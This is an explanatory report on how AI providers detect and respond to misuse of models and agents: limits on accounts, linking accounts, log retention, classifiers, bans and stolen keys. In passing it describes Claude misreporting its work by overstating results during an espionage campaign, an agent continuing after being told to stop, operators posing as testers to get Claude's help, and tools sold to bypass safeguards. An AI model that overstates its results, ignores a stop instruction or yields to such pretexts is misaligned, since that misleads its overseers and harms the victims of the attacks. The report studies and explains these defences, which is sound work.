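- 50 restrict passing the service on to others;
- 49 restrict getting around usage limits;
- 48 restrict account sharing;
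- 35 restrict holding several accounts or claiming free allowances repeatedly.

The last rule matters most for a per-account limit, and it is the least common of the five. The same study found 513 open-source projects that repackage free access as a separate service, 93% of them created in 2026. Ten of them had 89% of the stars that users gave these projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, so most of the others probably have few users. The count covers only published code that repackages free access, so it excludes the paid resale that the Chinese labs relied on.

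### Working out which accounts belong together

A per-account limit stops a determined customer only if the provider can tell which accounts that customer controls. The provider can then apply one limit to all of them or close them. Ansari lists one user spreading requests over many identities among the threats that anyone governing models in use has to deal with. Ansari also argues that checking customers is harder when they use a model than when they rent computers to train one, because the requests are numerous, small and often generated by software.

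Anthropic says it looks at metadata and signs of irregular activity, and tries to trace linked accounts to an organisation instead of banning them one by one. It doesn't publish the method in detail, but the cases it describes include four kinds of evidence, each of which would also match some honest customers.

| Signal | Example from Anthropic's cases | Honest accounts that could match |
|---|---|---|
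| Payment | Alibaba's first group of accounts paid with virtual cards | Staff whose employer issues virtual cards |
| Network | A reseller logged in through the same relays as a banned group | People in one office, university or privacy service |
| Timing | Alibaba's traffic moved to a second group soon after a ban | A class that signs up on the first day of term |
| Similar requests | Alibaba added the same fixed instruction to each request | Users of one popular harness, which sends the same opening text for all of them |

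Even a signal with a small error rate can flag many honest accounts, because they vastly outnumber the others. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, 5,000 of which belong to a reseller network, and a signal flags 90% of the network's accounts and 1% of the honest ones. That is 4,500 network accounts and 9,950 honest ones. Requiring a second, equally good signal would cut the number of honest accounts flagged to about 100 if the two signals' mistakes were unrelated, but often they are related. For example, students on one course may share a network, sign up in the same week and send nearly identical requests for the same assignment. Anthropic does not state in its report how often it links accounts wrongly, so outsiders can't judge how well it handles this problem.

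Even when a provider links accounts correctly, it can blame the wrong party. Some accounts in Alibaba's second group also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so the accounts shared a reseller rather than a lab. One account can also hide many people. The poxvirus grant application described earlier came through an account that a reseller had opened shortly beforehand and shared among more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days.

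The harm from wrongly flagging a customer depends on how the provider responds. A shared limit slows the customer down, while a ban can stop a business from working. Anthropic's identity check for suspicious accounts at least gives a wrongly flagged customer a way to keep access.

### OpenClaw and flat-rate subscriptions

API customers pay per token, but many people use Claude through a subscription with a flat monthly price and usage limits. According to Anthropic's *Legal and compliance*, the advertised limits are based on "ordinary, individual usage". Early in 2026, many subscribers connected their plans to OpenClaw, an open-source harness that can run agents day and night.

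Anthropic restricted the use of Claude subscriptions with outside harnesses in stages. 字母榜's *Anthropic刚说免费送Agent额度，结果2小时后就反悔了* (2026) reports that a change on Anthropic's servers first broke several of these harnesses, and that revised terms in February confined subscription logins to Anthropic's own products. From 4 April, subscribers could no longer use their plan's allowance for outside harnesses. They could still run OpenClaw on Claude, but had to pay by usage.

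Anthropic's stated reason was limited computing capacity, not misuse. An agent that runs all day on a $20 plan leaves less capacity for everyone else. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic as saying that subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools". 字母榜 cites an estimate that more than 135,000 copies of OpenClaw were running at the time.

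The reason is sound, but the rule depended on which software people chose rather than how much they used it, so somebody who ran OpenClaw for ten minutes a day lost access along with somebody who never switched it off. Anthropic offered a one-time credit equal to a month's subscription, according to TechRadar's *Bad news Claude users*, but this did not last heavy users long. Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead* reports that its analyst's use of the program for coding, reviewing documents and sorting files now cost $25 to $50 a day, or $750 to $1,500 over a 30-day month. The Next Web (2026) put the increase for some users at up to 50 times their previous bill. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, who had since joined OpenAI, called the decision a betrayal of open-source developers. Some users looked into running models on their own machines instead.

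A post on Google's developer forum, *Please stop banning paid Antigravity subscribers for using OpenClaw (Error 403)*, made a similar complaint. It said that Google had locked paying users out of Antigravity, its coding product, and rejected their appeals with automated replies. It argued that the bans did nothing about serious abusers, who open thousands of disposable accounts. The post gives only the customers' side, but the distillation campaigns support its point about disposable accounts.

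Anthropic has since backed away from its April rule, which stopped outside apps from drawing on subscription limits. In May it announced a separate monthly credit for agents, including OpenClaw, as VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third-party agent usage on Claude subscriptions* reported. It shelved the plan on 15 June, the day the credit was due to start, two hours after confirming it. Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* says that outside apps "still draw from your subscription limits". OpenClaw's setup guide, *Anthropic*, tells users that they can run the program through their own Claude Code login and have it count against their plan.

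In October Anthropic added monthly API credits to some of its more expensive plans. According to 新智元, the two Max plans it lists get $100 and $200, and Team plans get up to $500 to share, while the cheaper Pro plan gets nothing. New subscribers must wait seven days to claim the credits, which makes it harder to collect them with throwaway accounts. For the Forrester analyst, $100 would cover two to four days.

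Anthropic still forbids developers from routing their own customers' requests through subscription logins. A person may run an agent on their own plan, but the security firm needs an API key for the service it sells to the shop. The rule matters for more than revenue, because resellers use subscriptions too. Within weeks of Anthropic's ban in May, the operator of the platform for virologists was doing its development work on consumer subscriptions registered under new identities.

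## Logging each call and finding misuse in the logs

Rate limits won't catch a criminal who works slowly or spreads the work over many accounts. To find one, a provider has to check its call logs for what the requests contain, and it often has to compare requests made days apart.

### What a call log holds

One log entry can cover much of an agent's work. It holds the account, the time, the model's output and the whole input, which normally includes the earlier messages because the harness resends them. The entry for the last request in the shop's test would therefore contain most of the run, and a reviewer could use it to follow the agent from the login page to the order records.

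The same entry might contain the names and addresses of the shop's customers. When the agent fetched the orders, the harness sent them to the model as a tool result, and the provider logged them. A log used to detect data theft can therefore contain another copy of the stolen data, which is one reason companies care how long a provider keeps it.

By default, OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if OpenAI reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people. These logs may contain prompts, responses and the results of OpenAI's own classifiers. Some customers can get approval for zero data retention, which means that OpenAI does not keep their inputs and outputs after answering. In return, these customers become responsible for ensuring their users follow OpenAI's policies. Some services are not eligible, including OpenAI's interface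 for agents, which stores data until the customer deletes it.

### From classifier to human reviewer

Nobody can read millions of sessions a day, so providers first screen them with classifiers. A classifier is a program, often a small AI model, that scores text for signs of a particular kind of misuse. Some classifiers run while the customer is waiting and can block a request. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) explains that Anthropic uses this kind on its most capable models to stop ransomware development and mass data theft, among other things. Other classifiers scan stored logs afterwards.

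A person may then review what the classifier has flagged. For the Fable and Mythos models, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says staff cannot read stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled route, for instance after an automated flag. A log they cannot alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the conversations after 30 days unless its systems have flagged them or the law requires it to keep them.

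Misuse is rare, so reviewers can receive far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose a provider handles 10 million sessions a day, of which 100 are malicious. Its classifier catches 95% of the malicious sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. Reviewers would then receive 95 real alarms and about 10,000 false ones each day, so fewer than one in a hundred would be real. At 15 minutes per alarm, checking them all would take more than 300 people working eight-hour days.

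Providers can add a second stage, such as a slower and more expensive model that reads the flagged sessions in full. They can afford this because the second model runs on only about a thousandth of their traffic. The table assumes that the second stage keeps 90% of the true alarms, and shows the results if it clears most of the false alarms or only some of them.

| Set-up | Malicious sessions found | Harmless sessions flagged | Alarms that are real | Review time at 15 minutes each |
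|---|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier alone | 95 | About 10,000 | 0.9% | About 2,500 hours |
| Second stage clears 99% of false alarms | About 86 | About 100 | 46% | About 46 hours |
| Second stage clears 80% of false alarms | About 86 | About 2,000 | 4% | About 520 hours |

In the better case, six people could do the work of 300, but the second stage discards nine or ten real cases, on top of the five the first classifier missed.

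The result depends on whether the two stages make different mistakes. If the first classifier reacts to single words, such as the name of a well-known hacking tool in a student's essay, a second model that reads the whole essay will easily clear the student. An authorised security test is much harder to clear, because the second model sees the same text and has no better evidence that the shop consented.

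Deployed systems also miss misuse that looks obvious afterwards. Anthropic's September threat report describes three linked operations in which Chinese police and state security bodies used Claude to monitor petitioners and dissidents. In one, Claude refused to write a report on people the authorities wanted to suppress, but after further prompting it produced guidance naming ten private citizens to target. In another, Claude complied over many sessions and no safeguard intervened.

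### Misuse that shows only across many calls

In the dating-app case described earlier, which Anthropic labels GTG-15001, no classifier could have found the fraud in a single exchange, because nothing in a conversation revealed that the person at the other end believed the character was real.

The volume of each conversation was unremarkable too. The studio's 2.36 million messages come to roughly 500 per invented persona, or 36 a day, and fewer than 100 for each person deceived. The pattern appears only when someone groups the accounts and sees one business running thousands of characters. Even then, what made it a fraud was the promise in the studio's advertising that the apps' members were human.

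Repetition can also reveal who a customer works for. Another Chinese operation in the threat report had Claude process from 15 to more than 30 foreign news articles a day, score each for political sensitivity and format the results as a government briefing. Summarising a news article is an ordinary request, but Anthropic concluded from the daily volume that this was bureaucratic work rather than someone's occasional interest in the news.

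Anthropic gives further examples in its explanation of why it keeps data. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through, and each failed attempt on its own looks like a safeguard working. Espionage and extortion campaigns consist of many technical steps, most of which a system administrator might also take. Stolen credentials show up as a change in an account's behaviour, which a provider can recognise only if it knows how the account behaved before. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI adds a case that doesn't involve a criminal. It wants to notice when an agent keeps working after its user has told it to stop.

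Comparing sessions also leaves reviewers with fewer false alarms. Suppose the 10 million sessions in the example above come from 500,000 accounts with 20 sessions each, and all the malicious sessions come from five accounts. On a given day, an honest account has about a 2% chance of getting at least one false flag from the classifier, but only about one chance in 900,000 of getting three or more. If reviewers look only at accounts with three or more flags, they will almost certainly catch all five offenders and will wrongly pick out an honest account about once every two days.

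That result is too optimistic because it assumes that false flags fall at random, when in practice they cluster on particular customers. The shop's security firm would pass three flags early in every working day. And an attacker who spread the 100 sessions over 100 accounts would never get a second flag on any account, unless the provider could link the accounts by the methods described in the previous section.

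A provider could keep this kind of count without storing any conversations. But it would learn from the count only that the security firm has many flags. To find out whether the firm is attacking the shop's servers or a stranger's, someone has to read a record of what the agent did.

### What Anthropic learned from 832 banned accounts

Guru and colleagues at Anthropic studied what attackers' logs have in common. They examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyber activity. Automated safeguards had found some and Anthropic's investigators had found others. The team selected these accounts from the larger number banned in that period because it knew enough about each one's activity to match it to MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. The catalogue groups specific techniques, such as stealing stored passwords,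 under 14 broader tactics, such as gaining entry or avoiding detection.

The team summarized each account's activity and extracted the techniques from the summaries, which produced 13,873 observations. It also scored each account's risk from 0 to 100, based on the threat the person posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential damage.

The score adds its components. Security specialists more often multiply such factors, because an attack that lacks any one of them will fail. But multiplying would give a total of zero to a beginner who accidentally got a coding agent to produce a self-spreading attack, because the score for intent would be zero. Anthropic wanted to know about such cases, so it designed the score to rank what deserves attention rather than to predict which attacks will succeed.

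The share of the accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues attribute the rise to attackers asking more often for help inside networks they had already entered, and less often for malware to use later. For instance, requests to develop malware and similar tools fell by 12%, while searches for user accounts on a victim's systems rose by 8.9%.

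They concede that better detection may explain part of the rise. The way accounts were selected could also explain part of it, because the sample includes only accounts against which Anthropic has detailed evidence, and investigators may have become better at gathering evidence on serious attackers. The sample also excludes attackers whom Anthropic missed and honest customers whom it flagged, so it can't be used to measure how accurate the detection is.

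The more useful finding for anyone who monitors logs is that the number of different techniques a person uses is only weakly related to the risk they pose. The correlation was 0.27, so differences in the number of techniques account for about 7% of the variation in risk.

One reason is that AI has made it easier to use many techniques. The median account used 16, which Guru and colleagues say might, five years ago, have indicated a well-funded and experienced group. The most common techniques, such as disguising malicious files, were also about as frequent among the least dangerous attackers as among the most dangerous. Technical skill predicted the rest of the risk score almost as poorly, with a correlation of 0.28. It made no difference whether attackers used the chat window, the API or Claude Code, although 80% used Claude Code.

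A count of the techniques used in an attack doesn't measure how much of the attack Claude carries out on its own. GTG-1002, which ran an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, broke into government and critical infrastructure systems in several countries. It received the highest possible score, yet it used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts. It differed from those accounts in its harness, which let Claude carry out one stage of an attack after another and decide for itself what to do next.

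The best single warning sign was lateral movement, which means using one compromised machine to reach others on the same network. Only 54 accounts used Claude for it, and their average score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. Part of that gap may come from how Anthropic built the score, which rises with potential damage, and lateral movement increases that damage.

Anthropic says it is developing ways to detect long autonomous runs and other signs of an agent at work. These should help find groups like GTG-1002, but they will also flag the shop's tester, because a good penetration test is a long autonomous run in which an agent chains techniques together and tries to move from one server to the next. Detection therefore works best alongside verified access, which gives the reviewer some independent reason to believe the firm.

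### The dispute over retention

All of these comparisons require the provider to store some data. Many business customers had come to expect that it would store none, but in June 2026 Anthropic told them that it would make an exception for its strongest models.

From 9 June, anyone who used Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 had to accept 30 days of data retention. The rule applied on Anthropic's own platform and every cloud platform, and under Anthropic's original text, customers could avoid it only by using an older model. A company could keep zero retention for its other work by putting the new models in a separate workspace. On Amazon Bedrock, AWS blocked requests to the new models from accounts set to zero retention. Nothing changed for people on consumer plans, because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

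Anthropic predicted in a risk report that its data retention rule would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention", according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative*. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms were among those who could not use the models. Microsoft restricted its staff's use of them.

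The objections were partly about paperwork, because a company that lets another firm hold its data may have to notify all its customers and amend their contracts. Human review was a harder problem, because strict rules govern who may see privileged legal documents, inside financial information or reports on drug safety, and an Anthropic reviewer usually may not. With a false alarm rate of 0.1%, a law firm that ran 1,000 sessions a day would have about one harmless session flagged every day, and each flag could lead an outsider to open a client's file.

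### OpenAI's answer

On 19 August, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which it presented as a way to compare requests over time without breaking its promise of zero retention. Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a consultancy's reading of OpenAI's technical guide, describes the storage. Together with OpenAI's announcement, it gives this sequence:

1. A classifier flags an exchange, or a sampling rule selects it.
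2. The system encrypts the prompt and the response and writes them to cloud storage that the customer controls. They expire after 30 days, and the customer must not delete them sooner.
3. OpenAI keeps an index that shows where each record is, but no copy of the record.
4. Automated systems examine related exchanges together for signs of misuse.
5. If they find any, the customer gets the full alert. OpenAI gets only its category and severity, and uses these to decide whether to act against the account.
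6. The customer investigates, and can choose to show OpenAI the content if it wants to appeal.

So the customer's data is still stored for up to 30 days, though not by OpenAI. Sanchit Vir Gogia of the research firm Greyhound Research points out in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that this is unavoidable, because a system can't detect behaviour over time without keeping some record. According to Gogia, Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wants to hold the alert and leave the case details with the customer.

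If a provider stores only the exchanges that a classifier flagged or a sampling rule picked, investigators who later discover a new kind of misuse cannot search the rest of the old traffic for it.

OpenAI has also kept some ways to access content. It retains images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse so that staff can review and report them. Under what it calls Safety Retention, OpenAI can withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for particular models to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then read whatever the classifiers flag. OpenAI must notify the customer in writing beforehand, which is fair to honest companies but also gives a dishonest company time to move its work elsewhere.

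### Anthropic's change of course

Anthropic announced its own version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September. Anthropic says in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that it worked on the design with more than 100 companies, including the largest US banks. Customers can keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems scan a moving window of recent traffic for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and signs of stolen credentials. The customer's own staff review the flags, and no Anthropic employee needs to see the content.

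Anthropic does not charge for this, although the customer pays its cloud company for the storage. Staff may cost more. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer now has to find people to work through the alerts. A ten-person software company has no team for this, but a bank already has one that watches for misconduct by employees. That team knows which projects are genuine, so it may clear false alarms faster than Anthropic could.

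The arrangement should work well when the customer is the victim. A bank wants to know if someone has stolen its API key, and it can check in minutes whether its own developers sent the strange requests. The arrangement works badly when the customer is the offender, because a security firm that was attacking strangers' servers on purpose would receive the alert about its own attack. OpenAI's design is stronger in that case because OpenAI learns the category and severity of every alert, even if it can't read the evidence. Anthropic relies mainly on being careful about which companies it admits.

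Until the new system was ready, Anthropic let eligible companies use Fable with zero retention. The exemption covers their internal business applications, and Anthropic can withdraw it in response to misuse. Anthropic's real-time filters still check every request. The exemption probably wouldn't help the security firm, because the firm sells its agent's work to others and needs Mythos, which the exemption doesn't cover.

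The new system entered public beta on 24 November, as Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, reported. At the start of December, the position was as follows:

| Arrangement | Where the content stays | Who can read flagged content | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day rule for Fable and Mythos | Anthropic or the cloud company | Approved reviewers | In force since 9 June, and still the default |
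| Anthropic's temporary zero retention for Fable | Nowhere | Nobody | In force for eligible companies' internal use |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Customer's cloud storage | Customer's staff | Public beta; general release only announced |
| OpenAI's standard logs | OpenAI | OpenAI's reviewers | In force |
| Zero retention with Private Safety Processing | Customer's cloud storage | Customer's staff | In phased release since 22 September |
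| OpenAI's Private Retention | OpenAI, in encrypted form | Nobody, unless the law requires it | In OpenAI's current terms, for customers it notifies |

Anthropic has also said that it plans to extend its system to more products that other companies build on Claude. None of this applies to individual subscribers. The June rule still applies to their use of the strongest models, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*.

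### What the logs cannot show

Even a provider that kept every request forever would still depend on the harness to report the results of an agent's actions. Anthropic's threat report describes a group of extortionists who claimed they could control the charging current of electric-car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers. A log can show that an attacker made such a claim to the model, or that a tool returned the word "success", but only the energy company can check what happened to the chargers.

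If an attacker divides work between providers, each provider's logs show only part of it. When one company's model plans an intrusion and another's writes the software, the first log may look like a training exercise and the second like routine programming. Providers can share technical details of known attackers, as Anthropic does, but someone has to suspect misuse first.

Work can also be divided between a provider's model and one that runs locally. A consultant, probably based in Bamako, used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service, designed to monitor about 25 million SIM cards. The consultant had the warrant requirement removed from the part that writes a dossier on any phone number. Anthropic could see the software being built, but the finished platform runs on local models at the customer's site, so Anthropic can't log the phone numbers that officers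 enter.

Logs also make it easier to connect accounts than to identify the people using them, as the stolen keys and resold accounts described earlier show. In the news-briefing operation, Anthropic had high confidence that two groups of accounts belonged to the same customer, but only medium confidence that the customer was a contractor rather than a government office. In another Chinese operation, which compiled files on religious leaders, a user identified themselves to Claude as an information security officer for the state.

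Finally, a provider can't find misuse in logs it has deleted. Anthropic could still investigate the break-in it had overlooked for seven months because it had kept the transcripts of its own tests. If a customer's agent had done the same thing and no classifier had flagged it, a provider that keeps logs for only 30 days would have deleted the record six months before anyone looked.

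## Cutting off an agent that breaks the rules

A provider that finds signs of misuse in its logs has to decide how strongly to respond and how sure it needs to be before acting. Anthropic can act without proof if it suspects that a customer "may have violated" its usage policy. As a result, an honest customer can lose access because of work that only looked suspicious.

### Responses and the cost of a mistake

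Anthropic's policy uses suspicion as the test for every response, from a warning to termination, but in practice the harsher responses call for better evidence. The middle column below shows the evidence a careful provider would want before taking each step.

| Response | Evidence it calls for | Harm if the provider is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Block one request | A classifier's score for that request | The agent loses a step and may fail its task |
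| Answer with a weaker model | A request in a restricted field | Worse work, perhaps in the middle of a long job |
| Slow the account | Unusual volume, or several flags | Late results |
| Revoke a key | Signs that someone other than the owner is using it | Every program that relies on the key stops |
| Suspend the account | A pattern across requests, checked by a person | All the customer's agents stop until the review ends |
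| Ban the account | Deliberate or repeated violations | The customer may lose a product it built on the model |
| Warn victims and other providers | A confirmed target, or technical traces of the attacker | Needless alarm, and other providers may cut off the same innocent customer |
| Inform the authorities | Evidence of a crime, or a duty to report | An innocent person comes under investigation |
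| Sue | Evidence that will stand up in court, and a person or asset the court can reach | Legal costs and a public accusation |

A provider can block a harmful step before it happens, but it normally bans a customer only afterwards. A mistaken block also does little damage, so a provider can block on weak evidence. If a filter wrongly blocks one request in a thousand, a security test of 300 steps has about a one in four chance of being blocked at least once. A provider that banned customers at the first block would therefore ban about a quarter of its honest testers during their first test of that length.

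Suspending an agent halfway through a task can itself do damage. An agent cut off while moving a shop's orders from one database to another may leave some in each. A provider that suspects fraud but sees no immediate danger could refuse new tasks but let the agent finish its current one.

Anthropic's policy leaves less to judgement on child sexual abuse material. The company says it will report any it detects to the authorities, along with signs that a child may be at imminent risk of sexual abuse.

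A wrongly banned business has to persuade the provider to lift the ban, usually with evidence that isn't in the logs. The security firm could send its contract with the shop, the list of servers it had permission to test, and the name of someone at the shop who can confirm both. If a thief had used its key, the firm could show that the suspicious requests did not come from its own machines. A customer on OpenAI's zero retention system would also have to decide whether to disclose the flagged content. On Bedrock, AWS can suspend a customer that doesn't answer its questions, so a firm could lose access because it missed an email.

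None of this helps if nobody considers the appeal properly. The Google subscribers complained that they had received only automated replies. The business also can't work around the ban while it waits, because Anthropic prohibits replacement accounts and forbids other customers to give it access. A firm that depends on agents would be wise to have a second provider's model ready.

### How long offenders kept going

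The best-known case is the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group, GTG-1002, used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins. The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security companies and were running defensive tests. Claude then did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, at a peak rate of several operations a second.

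Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025, after sustained activity triggered its detection systems. Over the next ten days it banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It does not say when the campaign began, so it is unclear how long the activity went on before the bans.

An agent can do a lot in ten days. In one attack sequence Anthropic describes, Claude took one to four hours to find a flaw, exploit it and look around inside the system, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes on that stage. Extracting and sorting a database took another two to six hours. At that pace, someone whose account stayed open for one more day could have completed both stages at least twice.

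Three other cases better show how long misuse can last. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data and demand ransoms, and who may have hit at least 17 organisations in a month. The other two cases, from Anthropic's September 2026 report, involved stolen keys. GTG-50014 is Anthropic's label for suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it. GTG-50029 was a French-speaking, politically motivated hacker who attacked European political parties, media and think tanks.

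| Case | How long the misuse lasted | Known harm |
|---|---|---|
| Extortionist, 2025 | At least a month | 17 or more organisations possibly affected |
| GTG-1002 | Unknown before detection, then up to ten days | About 30 organisations targeted, a handful breached |
| GTG-50014 | About three weeks on one stolen key | A French retail chain breached, a nonprofit attacked further, an identity company probed |
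| GTG-50029 | A month on stolen keys | 42 organisations targeted, at least 14 breached |

Anthropic does not say what ended the three weeks in the GTG-50014 case. The owner may have noticed the bill and cancelled the key. Anthropic also chose these cases because they were notable, so an ordinary offender may last a much shorter time.

Still, the hacktivist broke into a new organisation about every two days on average. If the break-ins came at an even pace, a cut-off after one week would have spared about ten of the 14 victims. Another ShinyHunters affiliate took more than 2,100 sets of sign-in tokens, belonging to over 40 companies, in about 34 hours. Bans can shorten a campaign, but only a block during the attack can prevent a theft that quick.

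### When the account holder is also a victim

If a thief copies the key that the security firm's testing agent uses, the provider bills the firm for the thief's requests and sees what looks like a known tester starting to probe unfamiliar servers. The provider sees the same pattern when the firm gets a new client.

Anthropic says stolen keys are valuable to attackers, who can sell them, use computing power at someone else's expense, and disguise their activity. The hacktivist's software switched among several stolen keys to blend in with the owners' traffic. When ShinyHunters affiliates found a victim's AI keys during a break-in, they moved their attacks onto those keys. In all the cases Anthropic describes, the criminals took the keys from customers' systems, not from Anthropic's.

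Revoking the key stops the thief, but the firm's own programs send the same key, so their next requests fail too. The firm has to create a new key, install it wherever it used the old one, and restart whatever was running. If its testing agent and sales chatbot shared the key, both stop working. Giving each program its own key limits the damage and makes odd behaviour easier to spot, since a sales chatbot wouldn't normally probe servers.

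When the logs show a live attack on someone else's servers, the provider should usually revoke access first and contact the firm afterwards. If it leaves the firm a message in the evening and waits for a reply, it might not hear back until morning, and the cloud takeover described earlier needed only about three hours. If the provider can separate the thief's requests from the firm's, it can block only the thief's until the firm answers, though the hacktivist's blending made this difficult.

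A new key may not solve the problem either. Some criminals set up websites offering cheap access to several companies' models, then persuaded visitors to install malware, often disguised as a popular harness such as Claude Code. When a victim replaced a stolen key, the malware sent the criminals the new one. The firm therefore has to clean its machines before it installs the new key, and the provider may have to refuse it service until then.

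### After the ban

Banning an account stops the attacker from getting more help through it, but doesn't remove anything the attacker has already put on a victim's computers. The hacktivist hid a backdoor on one organisation's website, added a component that captured visitors' passwords, and tampered with the backups so that restoring them would bring the infection back. None of this needed Claude once it was in place. GTG-1002 also appears to have handed its access to other teams, who could carry on without opening a Claude account.

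The provider can't recover stolen data either. The hacktivist took an estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes of databases, including records of party donors and members, and prepared them for publication on a leak site. The hacktivist also built a dark web search service where anyone could look up people connected to the targeted political movement by name. ShinyHunters affiliates put more than a terabyte of one technology company's data on a public website to pressure the company to pay.

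A ban does interrupt work that still needs a model. GTG-20006, a Russian espionage group in the same report, had agents that checked whether security products detected its malware and rewrote the malware until it went undetected. A ban leaves the malware in place, but the group has to rewrite it by hand the next time a security company learns to recognise it. That gives defenders some time, at least until the group finds another model.

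Victims must do the rest of the clean-up, so warning them matters as much as the ban. The provider's logs may show which machines the agent entered and what it left there. An organisation whose backups were tampered with needs this information before restoring them. But the logs also contain the model's mistakes. During the espionage campaign, Claude often overstated its results, claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work or presenting public information as an important discovery. If a provider passed on such claims unchecked, a company could search for a break-in that never happened.

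An attacker who loses access to a model still has the harness. GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking group that targeted about fifty organisations, saved its target lists, stolen passwords and standing instructions between sessions so that its agents could resume a campaign where they had stopped. Another provider's model could use the same files. Several groups relied on attack harnesses that anyone can download, which can also work with more than one model.

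A banned attacker can move to another account quickly, as the distillation campaigns showed, and moving to another provider need not take much longer. The hacktivist was already using models from several companies to check one another's findings, and GTG-50020, the group that attacked AI companies, had stolen keys for several providers at once. No provider can ban an attacker who switches to an open-weight model, though the attacker may get worse results.

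### Microsoft and Storm-2139

Microsoft sued a group it calls Storm-2139, which had repeatedly used customers' keys to access the Azure OpenAI Service. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through that service. It first noticed the abuse in July 2024 and then worked out that the keys belonged to legitimate customers, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft claims its servers were illegally accessed to make unsafe AI content*.

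Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a network in which some members wrote tools to get around an AI service's safeguards, and others adapted the tools and sold access, often at several price levels. Customers used the tools to make images that Microsoft forbids, many of them sexual images of celebrities who had not consented. Microsoft counted thousands of harmful images. This case involved image generation more than agents, but the agent cases also involved stolen keys and resold access.

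On 19 December 2024 Microsoft sued ten people it could not yet name, as CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures* reported. Microsoft had discovered the abuse about five months earlier. It sued under federal laws against hacking, bypassing copyright protections, trademark abuse and racketeering, and made two claims under Virginia law.

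Microsoft could start disrupting the defendants without first finding them. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) argues that the Virginia court had jurisdiction partly because the group used web addresses ending in .org and .net, and the organisations that manage those endings are based in Reston, Virginia. The judge authorised Microsoft to seize a website central to the scheme, and the filings became public on 10 January 2025, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024).

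Some of the group's members speculated online about who the unnamed defendants were, and several suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to accuse others. One email described a service with more than 3,500 users. Members also posted the lawyers' names, personal details and photographs, which is a risk of suing that a provider avoids if it quietly closes an account instead.

In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names because of possible criminal investigations. It dropped its civil claims against one of those two, in Illinois, for the same reason. Microsoft also said it was preparing to refer the case to American and foreign law enforcement.

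The complaint treats the customers whose keys the thieves stole as victims. But Microsoft's standard agreement makes a customer responsible for "any use of the Products" that breaks the terms, which, read literally, could include use by a thief.

Microsoft says in *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a later summary of its cases, that it seized the domains the group used to sell access, cut off its revenue and limited its ability to misuse AI. The entry mentions no arrest, judgment or damages, although the same page reports arrests and prison sentences in other cases. Microsoft also sees the members' worried reaction as a sign of deterrence, but it doesn't show that they stopped. Some of them had versions of the tools for Google's cloud and several other companies' AI services, which Microsoft's safeguards could not protect.

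### Do bans only move the problem elsewhere?

A ban may achieve little against an attacker who can be back at work on another account the same day. Someone with a pool of stolen keys loses only one key, which cost almost nothing, and the reseller in the biology cases returned within days. An attacker who moves to a model on their own machine also becomes harder to watch, so the provider may know less after the ban than before.

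Microsoft's older cases suggest that disrupting an operation can still reduce misuse. Storm-1152, a Vietnamese operation, created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts and sold them to other criminals. After Microsoft seized its infrastructure, fraudulent sign-ups fell by about 60%. That figure comes from Microsoft and covers ordinary Microsoft accounts, not access to AI models, and some buyers may have switched to other companies' accounts. But sign-ups would not have fallen so far if another seller had taken over the trade in Microsoft accounts.

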